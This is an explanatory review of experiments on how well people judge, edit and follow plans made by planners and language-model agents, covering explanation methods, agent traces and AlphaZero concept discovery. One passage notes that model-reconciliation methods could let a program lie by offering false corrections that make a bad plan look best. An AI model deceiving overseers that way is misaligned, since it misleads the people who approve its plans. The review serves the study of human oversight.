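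Siu and colleagues also surveyed the research behind the claim and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called specifications in temporal logic interpretable, transparent or explainable to people. Three cited social science to support their method, and none had tested it on anyone but the authors.

The task was demanding because participants had to consider every plan that the rules allowed. Judging a single sequence of events seems easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from Greenman and others, who had asked students and researchers with training in a related logic whether a sequence satisfied a formula. Those participants did better, though they had only two answers to choose from. Right answers failed to clearly outnumber wrong ones only when the sequence broke the formula.

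### Asking people to show their work

If people approve a specification because they stop at the first winning plan, making them work through more examples might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, tested this with 55 people and a simpler game. A blue piece had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to a red piece. Each of the ten questions had two possible answers, valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50% on average.

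One group judged whether a specification was valid without having to draw routes. Two other groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the specification before calling it valid, or one losing route that obeyed it before calling it invalid. Software checked the routes of one of these two groups and rejected any that broke the rules.

The group that only answered scored 62%. The groups that drew routes scored 66% without checking and 67% with it, but the differences were not statistically significant. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took, from about 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Much of the difference between the overall score of 65% and the 45% score may come from having two answers instead of three.

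The routes help explain why the extra work achieved so little. Three winning routes don't prove that a specification is valid, because a single losing route is enough to make it invalid. In the group without checking, about a third of the routes broke the rules, so some people had misread the rules. But on invalid specifications, routes followed the rules more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The participants who gave these wrong answers could follow the rules well enough to find winning routes but missed the losing one.

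One participant had a better method, which was to search for failures: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find them and show them to the person who must decide, but they tested neither idea. Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect in their experiment, so it doesn't confirm the strong tendency to approve seen in the earlier one.

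Another approach is to let people check plain language instead of formulas. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a person's request into signal temporal logic, and software translates the formula back into plain language for the person to accept or correct. In one example, a user asks for a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The model writes F ("eventually") where it needs G ("always"), so the translation has the blind closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objects, and the model changes the operator.

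Ye and Yin tested this in 280 sessions with real users, using 40 requests with each of seven models. Users accepted a formula within ten rounds in 202 sessions (72%). Acceptance varied mostly by model. Users accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions with the four strongest models and in 3 of 40 with the smallest.

However, an accepted formula may still be wrong. Experts found that 629 of 634 accepted formulas were correct, but an automatic judge had accepted them, not users. When Ye and Yin ran a simulation in which the judge accepted 10% of wrong formulas, a medium-sized model's apparent success rate rose to 92%, while the share of its formulas that were correct fell from 76% to 62.5%. If real users lean towards approval as the capture-the-flag players did, a high acceptance rate could also hide wrong formulas.

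Their users also had an easier task, because they compared a restatement with what they had meant, while the players had to work out what would follow from a set of rules. A manager who reads that the refrigerator must have power "at some moment" before noon might well object to the wording. But even a clearly written plan that relies on the mains could look fine to a manager who hasn't heard about the power cut.

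### Everyday plans from a language model

Most people who approve a machine's plan see it as a list of steps. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such a list. The researchers recruited crowd workers online and kept the results of 248. Each person worked through six tasks with an agent, a language model that can use software tools. For each task, the agent wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the original plans were flawed and three were sound.

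Participants were in one of four groups:

- *Automatic planning, automatic execution*: they could change neither the plan nor the actions.
- *Automatic planning, user-involved execution*: they could not change the plan, but they could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent proposed it.
- *User-involved planning, automatic execution*: they could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the agent started, but not intervene afterwards.
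- *User-involved planning, user-involved execution*: they could do both.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He et al. rated the plans from 1 to 5 and counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated lower. Someone who trusted all six original plans would score 50%, and every group averaged 50% or 51%.

| Task | Rating of original plan | Calibrated trust (range across the four groups) | Average rating after editing (two groups) | Success when fully automatic |
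|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | 2 | 11–27% | 2.3 and 2.4 | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 11–21% | 2.9 and 2.9 | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 3–10% | 2.7 and 2.9 | 44% |
| Set weekday alarms | 5 | 80–97% | 4.3 and 4.8 | 95% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 82–90% | 4.6 and 4.8 | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 75–85% | 4.7 and 4.6 | 6% |

Averaged over the tasks, the two groups that saw only the original plans trusted 87% of the sound plans and 87% of the flawed ones. They scored high on sound plans and low on flawed ones because they trusted most plans of either kind, so their approval of a plan didn't indicate whether it had a flaw.

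This result is less damning than it first appears, as the last column of the table shows. The credit-card plan lost marks because it had no step for looking up the full card number, but the agent usually managed without one. People who trusted that plan were therefore scored as wrong, even though they were mostly right about the outcome. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request, so people were scored as right for trusting a plan that nearly always failed.

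The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both trades into its second step, but the agent could perform only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Between 80% and 89% of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it, and it failed every time. After the execution stage, slightly more than half of them still trusted the result.

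Still, a person could have carried out that plan without trouble, because they would read "buy euros" and "sell US dollars" under one heading and do both. The flaw lay in how the agent turned steps into actions. The tutorial had explained the rule for this, but causal reconstruction would not normally include it, so someone could have known what every step was for and still approved the plan.

### When editing makes a plan worse

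Editing a plan tests whether people can repair it as well as judge it, and in this experiment editing did more harm than good. The average rating fell by a statistically significant amount for all three sound plans and for the television repair plan. On the alarm task, the agent succeeded 95% and 89% of the time in the groups that could not edit, but 75% and 82% of the time in the groups that could. He and colleagues excluded four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans, so the harm may have been slightly greater.

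Editing clearly helped only with the currency plan, which needed one step split in two. Even then, the success rate rose from zero to 10% and 13%.

These results would make sense if people could not tell which plans needed work. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and since half of the plans already had the highest possible score, many of the changes could only make the plans worse. Others left the plans alone without good reason. One wrote that planning was challenging and that "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". He et al. think the tidy, numbered layout made the plans seem trustworthy.

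Stepping in during execution worked somewhat better. On the Japan trip task, people who could correct individual actions raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. They could compare the itinerary the agent had picked with the request, which is easier than predicting from the plan that the agent would pick a bad one. The improvement did not extend reliably to the other tasks.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. About a third of the runs with a top-rated plan went wrong because of execution errors, but that figure is no guide to current agents. The researchers chose the proportion of flawed plans, so it doesn't show how often any model plans badly.

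The findings about people don't depend on the model in the same way. A better model would produce fewer flawed plans, so people who approve everything would be right more often. But if they trust flawed plans as readily as sound ones, they would still catch none of the remaining flaws. If one plan in a hundred is flawed, reviewers who approve everything are right 99% of the time, and an organisation that looks only at overall accuracy could conclude that they are excellent.

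Experience with such systems may not help. Participants who had used automatic assistants more were slightly worse at knowing when to trust the outcome (a correlation of about −0.2) and saw less risk in relying on the agent. The experiment can't show whether flaws in a stronger model's plans would be harder to notice.

### Tracing a short plan

People judge a plan better when they can trace it step by step. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, gave 30 people eight plans each for a robot with two grippers that moves balls between rooms. The participants knew where everything started, where it had to end up and what the robot could do. A typical mistake in the plans was to have the robot move from room 1 to room 2 when it was in room 3. In causal-link terms, no earlier step had produced the condition that the move needed, and a careful reader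 could see this by tracking the robot's position.

Two plans came from each of four sources. One source was a conventional planning program, whose plans were always right. The other three used the language model GPT-4o, whose plans were right half of the time. Participants saw GPT-4o's plans alone, with an explanation, or with a chance to have the model rewrite part of the plan. They accepted or rejected each plan, so guessing would score 50%.

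| Source of the plan | Correct decisions | When the participant decided |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 88% | Before learning whether the plan was right |
| Language model | 76% | Before learning whether the plan was right |
| Language model with explanation | 88% | After learning whether the plan was right |
| Language model with rewriting | 69% | After seeing the rewritten plan |

The score of 76% is the best evidence here that people can judge a machine's plan, since approving every plan would have scored 50%. The score rose to 88% with explanations, a statistically significant improvement. But the researchers wrote each explanation by hand and began it by stating whether the plan was correct. Participants could have scored 100% by repeating that statement, so the improvement isn't evidence that explanations help people judge plans.

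About one answer in eight went against the stated verdict, even though participants earned a bonus for accuracy. This suggests that some people were not paying attention, so a careful reader may do better than 76%.

The results for rewriting showed the opposite pattern. Participants chose one of two places in the plan, and the model rewrote everything from there on. Their average trust afterwards was 4.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for the language model alone, but their accuracy was lower. With so few participants, neither difference was statistically significant. The direction is still worrying, because the same model wrote the new version, which was not guaranteed to be any better. Chen and colleagues suspect that people examined a plan less critically after helping to change it.

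Trust did follow quality in one respect. Participants rated their trust in the conventional planner at 5.7 and in the language model at 4.0 before they learned whether the current plan was right. They could draw on feedback about earlier plans and also check the steps themselves. Participants in He and colleagues' study were less able to do either, since a flaw such as two trades under one heading is visible only to someone who remembers how the agent works.

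### Asking what a plan takes for granted

In the gripper game, the problem statement contained every relevant fact. Real plans depend on facts that nobody has written down, such as the clinic having mains power at noon. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking people about such assumptions makes them more critical. A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes users stop and think before they can continue.

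The 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plans for writing tasks, along with drafts that followed those plans. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans. One contained an inappropriate step, one lacked an essential step and one included irrelevant steps. Each error was plausible and carried over into the draft. Participants judged how ready the work was, answered any questions their group received, and then judged its readiness again.

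One group picked a step and said what the AI system must have assumed in choosing it. Another named the most critical step and said what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed.

The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental workload. Asking both questions was no better and possibly worse. But users thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its customers would probably pick the less effective one.

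The vaccine plan illustrates a possible reason for the difference, though the experiment did not test it. If the clinic's manager asks what assumption lies behind "put the vaccine in the refrigerator," the answer is that the refrigerator will stay cold, which leads to the question of its power supply. If the manager instead asks what would happen if that step failed, the vaccine would spoil whether the plan was sound or flawed, so the answer does little to help the manager tell which it is.

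### Trained operators, long plans and repairs

Hardly any of these participants resembled an operator who approves plans for a living, which is typical of the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers. The experts in the capture-the-flag study knew the notation but had no practice checking specifications by hand. A pharmacist who handles vaccine every day might immediately ask about the power supply, and no experiment with crowd workers can measure that advantage. Training isn't complete protection, though. In an experiment on rerouting flights, pilots chose a poor route after a computer suggested it.

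The plans were also short, with at most six steps in the writing study and ten in one of the gripper plans. A thorough check for threats compares every step with every causal link, so the vaccine plan, with four steps and six main links, needs at most 24 comparisons. A plan with ten times as many steps and links could require 2,400. Nobody would make them all, so reviewers of long plans must rely on samples, summaries or the planner's reputation, and these experiments did not test how well people judge plans that way. Studies of agent traces, which are logs of what a software agent did, cover finished work rather than plans awaiting approval.

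The largest omission in these experiments is repair after something has gone wrong. Conditions never changed while a plan was being carried out. The red players did not move, no van broke down and the electricity stayed on. Participants in the study by He and colleagues came closest to repairing a plan in progress, because half of them could correct the agent's actions, but none could return to the plan once execution had begun. A participant who noticed during execution that the agent was about to skip the sale of dollars could not add the missing step.

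## Does explaining a plan, or choosing a plainer one, help people follow it?

The clinic's manager would probably have stopped objecting to the generator van once someone mentioned the power cut. Planning researchers have built a theory of explanation on cases like this, where a person and a program disagree about a plan because they start from different facts. The program can either correct the person's facts or choose a plan that makes sense to the person without the correction.

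### Correcting what the person believes

Sreedharan and colleagues use the term "model reconciliation" for correcting the person's facts. The best plan in the machine's model of the world can fail to be the best in the person's model. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model that makes the plan the best in both.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, state this formally. Let R be the model that the machine plans with, which contains the starting facts, the goal and the available actions. Let H be what the person takes that model to be. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M. If π_R is the cheapest plan in R and π_H is the cheapest in H, the machine's plan puzzles the person when

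C(π_R, H) > C(π_H, H)

The machine then offers a set of corrections, E, which turns H into an updated model H′. The explanation is complete if nothing beats the machine's plan in the updated model:

C(π_R, H′) ≤ C(π, H′) for every plan π that reaches the goal

To find E, a program lists the differences between R and H and searches for a set of them that meets this condition.

In the vaccine example, suppose every step counts equally, so the best plan is the shortest one that reaches the goal. In the manager's model, it's enough to drive the vaccine to the clinic and put it in the refrigerator, so the program's four-step plan looks twice as long as necessary. Once the manager's model includes the power cut, the two-step plan no longer reaches the goal, and the four-step plan becomes the shortest that does. The two models may differ in a dozen other ways, but the manager doesn't need to hear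 about them.

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish four kinds of explanation:

| Kind | What it contains | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the two models | The plan is best, but the person may have a lot to read |
| Plan patch | Only the differences that concern actions in the plan | The plan will work |
| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan best | The plan is best, given what the person now believes |
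| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that make the plan best and that later corrections cannot overturn | The plan is best and will stay so |

A plan patch may not show why a plan is needed. If the manager thinks the van carries chairs, the patch would mention the generator. The manager would then agree that the plan works but still see no need for it.

The difference between minimally complete and monotonic explanations matters when a person and a program work together for a long time. Suppose the manager believes the dentist upstairs is on holiday and has left a working generator locked in her surgery. In fact she is back, but her generator is at the repair shop. Mentioning the power cut alone is a minimally complete explanation, because the manager thinks nobody can get at the dentist's generator. An hour later, while explaining another plan, the program mentions that the dentist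 has returned. The manager now believes there is a cheaper source of power upstairs, and the van looks pointless again. A monotonic explanation would have included the broken generator from the start.

All this requires the program to have a good idea of what the person believes, which is hard for software at a depot an hour away. These methods also treat the program's model as the standard. If the manager knows that the shop next door would lend its generator, but the program has no record of this, a program that counts anything missing from its data as false might "correct" the manager's true belief. Sreedharan and colleagues also discuss how the same techniques can be used to lie, since a program that represents a person's beliefs could look for false corrections that make a bad plan seem best.

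### A test with rescue maps

Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation on people in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building has a current map. Its human commander outside has an old one, which may not show rubble that now blocks a corridor or a gap that has opened in a wall.

In one experiment, 22 students played the robot. They saw the true map with a plan marked on it, next to the commander's faulty map, and annotated the faulty map to show that the plan would work and was the best available. Each explained 12 plans. The twelve students who could add as much as they liked mostly marked every difference. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people who need to be brief seem to pick out the facts that the theory predicts. But the students were more confident that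 map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many wrote extra notes, some of which compared the plan with particular alternatives and their costs.

In another experiment on the same 12 maps, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of the robot's plans was the best one or merely one that worked. A right answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. They could also skip a map, or ask for an explanation and lose 5 points.

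People who asked for an explanation usually judged the plan correctly. Most did so even on several maps where a plan patch could show only that the plan would work, so they weren't simply calling every plan the best. Most participants also said the explanations were helpful and easy to understand.

However, every plan in the experiment worked. The researchers had warned participants that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan, but only to discourage guessing. The results therefore don't show whether explanations help people reject a plan that will fail, which is the judgement that matters most to an operator. They also don't show how much the explanations helped, because no group judged the plans without them. And a corrected map is an unusually convenient explanation, since the commander can trace the route on it.

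### "Why not this instead?"

The students who compared the plan with alternatives were answering a kind of question people often ask about plans. For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 people videos of three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions about them. About 90% were contrastive, meaning they took the form "why A rather than B?" The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out. Another 35 asked why it used one action rather than another at a particular point.

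Krarup and colleagues built a system that answers such questions by planning again:

1. The user picks a question from a menu and fills in the details, such as "Why is the van in the plan, rather than not being used?"
2. The system turns the question into a constraint. Here, no plan may use the van.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning model and runs the planner.
4. It displays the new plan beside the original, with the differences highlighted and both costs shown.
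5. The user accepts one of the plans or adds another constraint.

The system doesn't need to represent what the user believes. Users can also ask a question to object to a plan, and they may be right. When Krarup and colleagues tested the planner with randomly generated questions, many of the resulting plans for the harder problems were better than the originals. The planner hadn't found the best plan the first time, and the constraint added by a question sometimes led it to a better one.

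For the vaccine plan, though, the method gives a poor answer. If the program's model contains no other source of power, forbidding the van leaves no possible plan. Krarup and colleagues leave explaining such failures to future work. The manager would learn that the program can't find a plan without the van, but not that there is a power cut. This problem is unlikely to be rare, because the most popular type of question, which asks about leaving an action out, is also difficult for the planner. In the random test, the planner found no plan within its time limit for 30 of the 120 questions of this type, compared with 56 of the 720 questions of other types.

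Krarup and colleagues then had 20 volunteers use the system to understand a plan for a warehouse. Half saw the highlighted comparison and the costs, and the other half saw only the two plans side by side. Those with the highlighting were more satisfied, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 instead of 3. The experiment measured how people felt about the explanations, not what they understood, because nobody had to judge, predict or repair anything. Both groups could ask questions, so the comparison tests the highlighting more than contrastive explanation itself.

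The users' comments are more informative than their ratings. Users liked seeing how a change affected the plan, but one wanted the system to be "explaining the rules for the plan", and another wanted the logic behind the choice of each action. They had seen that the alternative was worse and still wanted to know why. A list of causal links and threats would contain some of the reasons, but a comparison of two plans leaves the user to work them out.

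### Choosing a plan that needs less explaining

An *explicable plan* is one close to what the person would have expected. Chakraborti and colleagues describe it as a plan whose cost in the person's model is as close as possible to that of the best plan in that model. A robot might take a corridor that is actually longer because it is the shortest route on the commander's old map. Nobody would then need to tell the commander about the rubble elsewhere.

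The drawback is that the robot really does have to take the longer corridor. A machine can also compromise by explaining part of the difference and giving up part of the quality. One way to strike the balance is to choose the plan π and corrections E that minimise

|E| + α × [C(π, R) − C(π_R, R)]

where π must be the best plan in the person's model after the corrections. |E| is the number of corrections, and the bracket is the extra cost of π over the machine's best plan. The weight α says how many corrections it is worth making to save one unit of cost.

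In the commander experiment, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. The compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction, and the explicable plans cost 16 and needed none. These averages come from different sets of cases, so they are only a rough guide to the price of explicability, but they show how the formula works:

| Plan | Corrections | Extra cost | Total if α = 0.1 | Total if α = 0.3 | Total if α = 1 |
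|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's best | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |
| Compromise | 1 | 3 | 1.3 | **1.9** | 4.0 |
| Explicable | 0 | 10.5 | **1.05** | 3.15 | 10.5 |

With these numbers, explaining the best plan is the right choice when α is above 0.5. If a unit of cost is a minute of the robot's time and a correction takes ten seconds to read, there seems to be little reason to choose the explicable plan. That might change if the commander is busy with five other robots or the radio link is poor.

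Compromise plans may not be a good trade-off either. Participants asked for explanations about as often when they saw a compromise plan as when they saw the machine's best one, presumably because both looked wrong on the old map. They asked much less often about explicable plans, though still about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these remaining requests to caution and to the effort of working out the best route, even on a map the person believes is correct.

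The definition therefore overlooks people who share the machine's model but find the plan too complicated to follow. Krarup and colleagues observe that research on explicable plans has not seriously considered this group. These people would need a shorter or simpler plan, and correcting their facts wouldn't help. A plan that fits someone's beliefs may also not suit their skill level, which the partner-aware chess agents tried to match.

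Sometimes no explicable plan exists. The manager expects the vaccine to go into a refrigerator that runs on mains power, but no version of that plan works during the power cut, so the program can only explain the different plan it chose.

### Making the goal obvious

A *legible* plan lets an observer work out the goal early, while an *explicable* plan fits the expectations of someone who may already know the goal. Suppose a delivery van could be going to either a clinic or a hospital, and the quickest routes to both follow the main road for most of the way. Taking the main road is explicable, but a slower road that leads only to the clinic is more legible, because anyone watching the van can soon rule out the hospital.

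Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, turn this into a calculation. For each possible goal g, they compare the cost of the best plan with the cost of the best plan that includes the actions seen so far:

R(g) = (cost of the best plan for g) / (cost of the best plan for g that includes those actions)

A ratio of 1 means that the actions are perfectly sensible for that goal. If the goal is g, the chance of seeing those actions is proportional to e^(R(g)/τ), where a smaller τ represents an observer who draws sharper conclusions.

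Suppose the quickest trip to the clinic takes 60 minutes and the quickest to the hospital takes 50. On the main road both ratios are 1, so an observer with no other information gives each goal a 50% chance. If the van turns onto the slower road, the clinic trip will take 66 minutes in all, a ratio of 0.91 (60/66), while a trip to the hospital would take 100 minutes, a ratio of 0.5 (50/100). With τ = 0.25, the chance that the van is going to the clinic rises to about 84%. Persiani and Hellström average the score over every step, so a plan scores higher if it rules out other goals early. Their program generates up to 200 plans for the goal and picks the one with the best score after a penalty for length.

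They tested it on nine standard sets of planning problems. Without a penalty for length, the most legible plans for a delivery problem scored about 3.1 times as high on legibility as the shortest plans, but were 3.2 times as long. In a block-stacking problem, they scored 2.4 times as high and were more than six times as long, partly because the program could add loops of actions that served only to signal the goal. With a modest penalty, the delivery plans scored 43% higher than the shortest plans and were only 17% longer. In a grid problem, legibility hardly improved at any plan length.

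The observer in these tests was the same mathematical model that the program had used to choose the plans, so the scores don't show whether a person would recognise the goals sooner. Persiani and Hellström cite an experiment by Dragan and colleagues in which people worked beside a robot arm. Legible movements made the collaboration more fluent and made the robot seem easier to interpret. But the goal of an arm reaching for a cup is easier to recognise than the goal of a delivery schedule. Legibility also wouldn't help the clinic's manager, who already knows the goal and wants to know what the generator has to do with it.

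### Explanations that make checking cheap

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's advice. In one example, an AI system says that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person can trust the answer blindly, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If the system highlights its route, the person can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall.

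Fok and Weld compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. Checking an explanation can sometimes confirm an answer but not rule it out. If the explanation is a route that crosses a wall, it is wrong, but another route may still exist.

Unlike the highlighted route, a typical explanation in the research literature lists the features that most influenced a prediction, such as a defendant's age and number of previous arrests. This describes how the system reached its answer but gives the person no way to check whether the answer is right. In Fok and Weld's view, it hardly matters for a single decision whether such a description is faithful to the system's real reasoning.

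They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification, and checked whether the person and the AI system together did better than either alone. The team did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who received only the system's answer and its level of confidence also did better than either alone.

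The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published. The kind of explanation also varies with the kind of task, so their effects are hard to separate. The five successes involve mazes and questions whose answers people can look up or reason through, while many of the failures involve predictions about crime, income or prices, which no explanation could settle in advance. The closest to a fair comparison is on multiple-choice questions about long texts, where written rationales didn't produce a team better than its members, but interactive ones did.

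The underlying economics are simple. If a check always finds the flaw, it is worth making when

cost of checking < chance of a flaw × damage the flaw would do

If one plan in a hundred is flawed and a flaw ruins a batch of vaccine, a check is worth making only if it costs less than a hundredth of the batch's value. A call to the electricity company costs far less than that, but tracing every link in a long plan may cost more. With an explanation that mentions the power cut, the manager knows which call to make.

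The argument also explains some of the earlier results. Rewriting formal rules in plain English didn't help people judge them, and it wouldn't have reduced the work of checking, because people still had to search through every plan the rules allowed. The map corrections in the rescue study did reduce that work. It is less clear that they could have done so for a large building, because checking that no other plan is better means considering every alternative, which is much harder than going through one plan's steps to check that it works.

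Fok and Weld limit their claim to accepting or rejecting advice, and it should not be extended to carrying out a plan. Knowing why the generator matters helps when the van breaks down, whether or not it made the plan easier to approve that morning.

### Recommendations for unmanned vehicles

The best evidence that explanations can help people reject bad plans comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second choice. The display gave one of three levels of information about the agent's reasoning, and every participant completed eight missions at each level.

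The agent's advice was wrong in three missions out of eight, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Anyone who always accepted its first choice would have been right 62.5% of the time. Performance improved as the display gave more information, and these are the gains in correct use and correct rejection that the National Academies reported. Trust and usability ratings also rose. Response times and workload did not, although earlier research had found that better performance came with increases in both.

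The agent's errors came from leaving out outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. This probably made the extra information about the agent's reasoning valuable, since an operator who knows what the commander wants can see that the reasoning omits it. This comparison takes little effort, as Fok and Weld's argument requires. The vaccine case is the reverse, because the program has the crucial fact and the manager lacks it. An explanation would be less likely to expose an error if the operator lacked the knowledge to recognise it.

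### Reading the record of an agent's work

Language-model agents often display a trace of their reasoning and actions as they work. The trace is meant to let users find mistakes, but it can run to many screens. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how well such traces work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent searched the web and carried out small tasks in a browser.

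One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and guessed it. Participants could see the guess if they read far enough into the trace, but only three noticed it.

The researchers then designed three summaries for people to use when checking finished work. These were a flowchart of the steps, a short text that linked each claim to a screenshot, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' comments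 also suggest that the design mattered, because people who accepted wrong answers often said that the steps looked reasonable.

A sensible series of steps is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the error is usually in how the agent carried out one of the steps. This supports Fok and Weld's distinction between describing a process and making its result easier to check.

The last experiment was less favorable to the researchers' approach. They built an interface around the specification, linking each requirement to the relevant place in the trace, and compared it with the ordinary display. Half of the answers participants checked were wrong. Participants who found an error did so faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary display, which is not a meaningful difference in a study this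 small. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer were also more confident about it with the new interface, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

The design of the checklist may be to blame. The interface showed a green tick whenever the trace recorded that the agent had met a requirement, even when the trace was wrong. Some participants may have taken a row of ticks to mean that the answer had already been checked. Many also checked the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed a mistake elsewhere. An explanation can make part of an answer easy to verify and draw attention away from the rest. Participants could also use the web, and several did the task again themselves, which would have helped them equally with either display.

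All of them were judging finished work. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what people can do while the agent is still running. Of the 12 daily agent users they interviewed, ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and most found the traces hard to read. The researchers then built Sidecar, a side panel that picks out decisions the user never specified, such as the formula that an app for organising a shared meal uses to calculate how many dishes people should bring.

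Sixteen people used an agent with and without the panel to make short videos or web prototypes. With it, six discovered unwanted decisions during the run, when they could still stop the agent or change their instructions. Participants also felt more involved in the work. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7, partly because the suggestions came too fast or were about work too far ahead. A designer who was shown details of an algorithm said she would rather have heard about the fonts and spacing. Pu and colleagues didn't measure whether the finished videos and prototypes were better.

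The unstated decisions in the panel resemble the hidden assumptions that helped reviewers of writing plans be more critical. It takes people less effort to disagree with a specific decision than to reconstruct what the agent did, though this helps little if they have no opinion on the matter.

### An agent that announces what it is doing

An AI agent can also explain its plan one subtask at a time while it works with someone. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested this with 38 people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Their partner was a trained agent that chose a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and then made the moves to carry it out. The agent displayed its current subtask as text for some participants, spoke it aloud for others, and did neither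 for a control group.

Players who received messages scored lower on average than those who didn't, with 114 points against 125, but the difference was not significant. They improved faster from one session to the next, by 9.3 points instead of 4.6, but this difference was not significant either, and their best scores were no higher. The faster improvement may mean that the messages helped people learn, or only that they hindered people at the start. Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until the later sessions.

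Participants rated their bond with the agent lower when it spoke (3.2 out of 7) than when it used text (4.3) or stayed silent (4.7). Fernandes and Sardinha think the voice led people to expect a partner that would do what it said. The agent chose its subtask again at every moment, so a message could be accurate when the player heard it but out of date a second later. A participant in the text group noticed that the agent "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B ...".

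These messages explained very little, giving only the current subtask and not why the agent had chosen it or what would come next. Most of the players were also experienced gamers. Fernandes and Sardinha describe an earlier experiment by Paleja and colleagues in which status messages helped Minecraft novices, while explanations made experts perform worse. A driver who has never delivered to the clinic might be glad to hear that the van is going there first, while one who makes the trip every week might prefer not to be told.

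Having the agent commit to a sequence of subtasks would probably help, because its partner could then plan around them. One participant who had heard the voice said that knowing the agent's next action was not enough to coordinate with it, because they couldn't tell it to do something else. The participant would have preferred to divide up the tasks.

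## Can people learn a machine's plans from what is found inside the model?

Unlike a conventional planning program, a neural network has no list of causal links that people can read. It converts its input into long rows of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them from layer to layer until the last layer produces an answer. Any reasons the network has for a plan are somewhere in those numbers.

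Interpretability researchers have found signs of planning in the activations of several networks. In one project, researchers also taught some of what they found to four people. That is a small sample, but it is the best evidence that looking inside a model can help people understand its plans.

### Searching for concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside the self-taught chess program AlphaZero for ideas that only the machine had but that the best human players could learn. Most interpretability research looks for ideas that people already have. A revised version of the paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in PNAS in 2025.

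They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that the network stores each one as a direction in its activations. A direction is a set of weights, *v*, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a chess position.

To find concepts that lie behind plans, they used AlphaZero's search as well as its network. From any position, the search explores many lines of play, prefers one and rejects the others. If the preferred line serves some purpose, a concept connected with that purpose should score higher along it than along the rejected lines. For each concept, they therefore looked for the weights that

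minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t and j

Here z⁺(t) stands for the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t, j) stands for the activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branched off at move *j*. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Minimising it pushes most weights to zero, which makes the direction *sparse* and keeps irrelevant information out of the concept.

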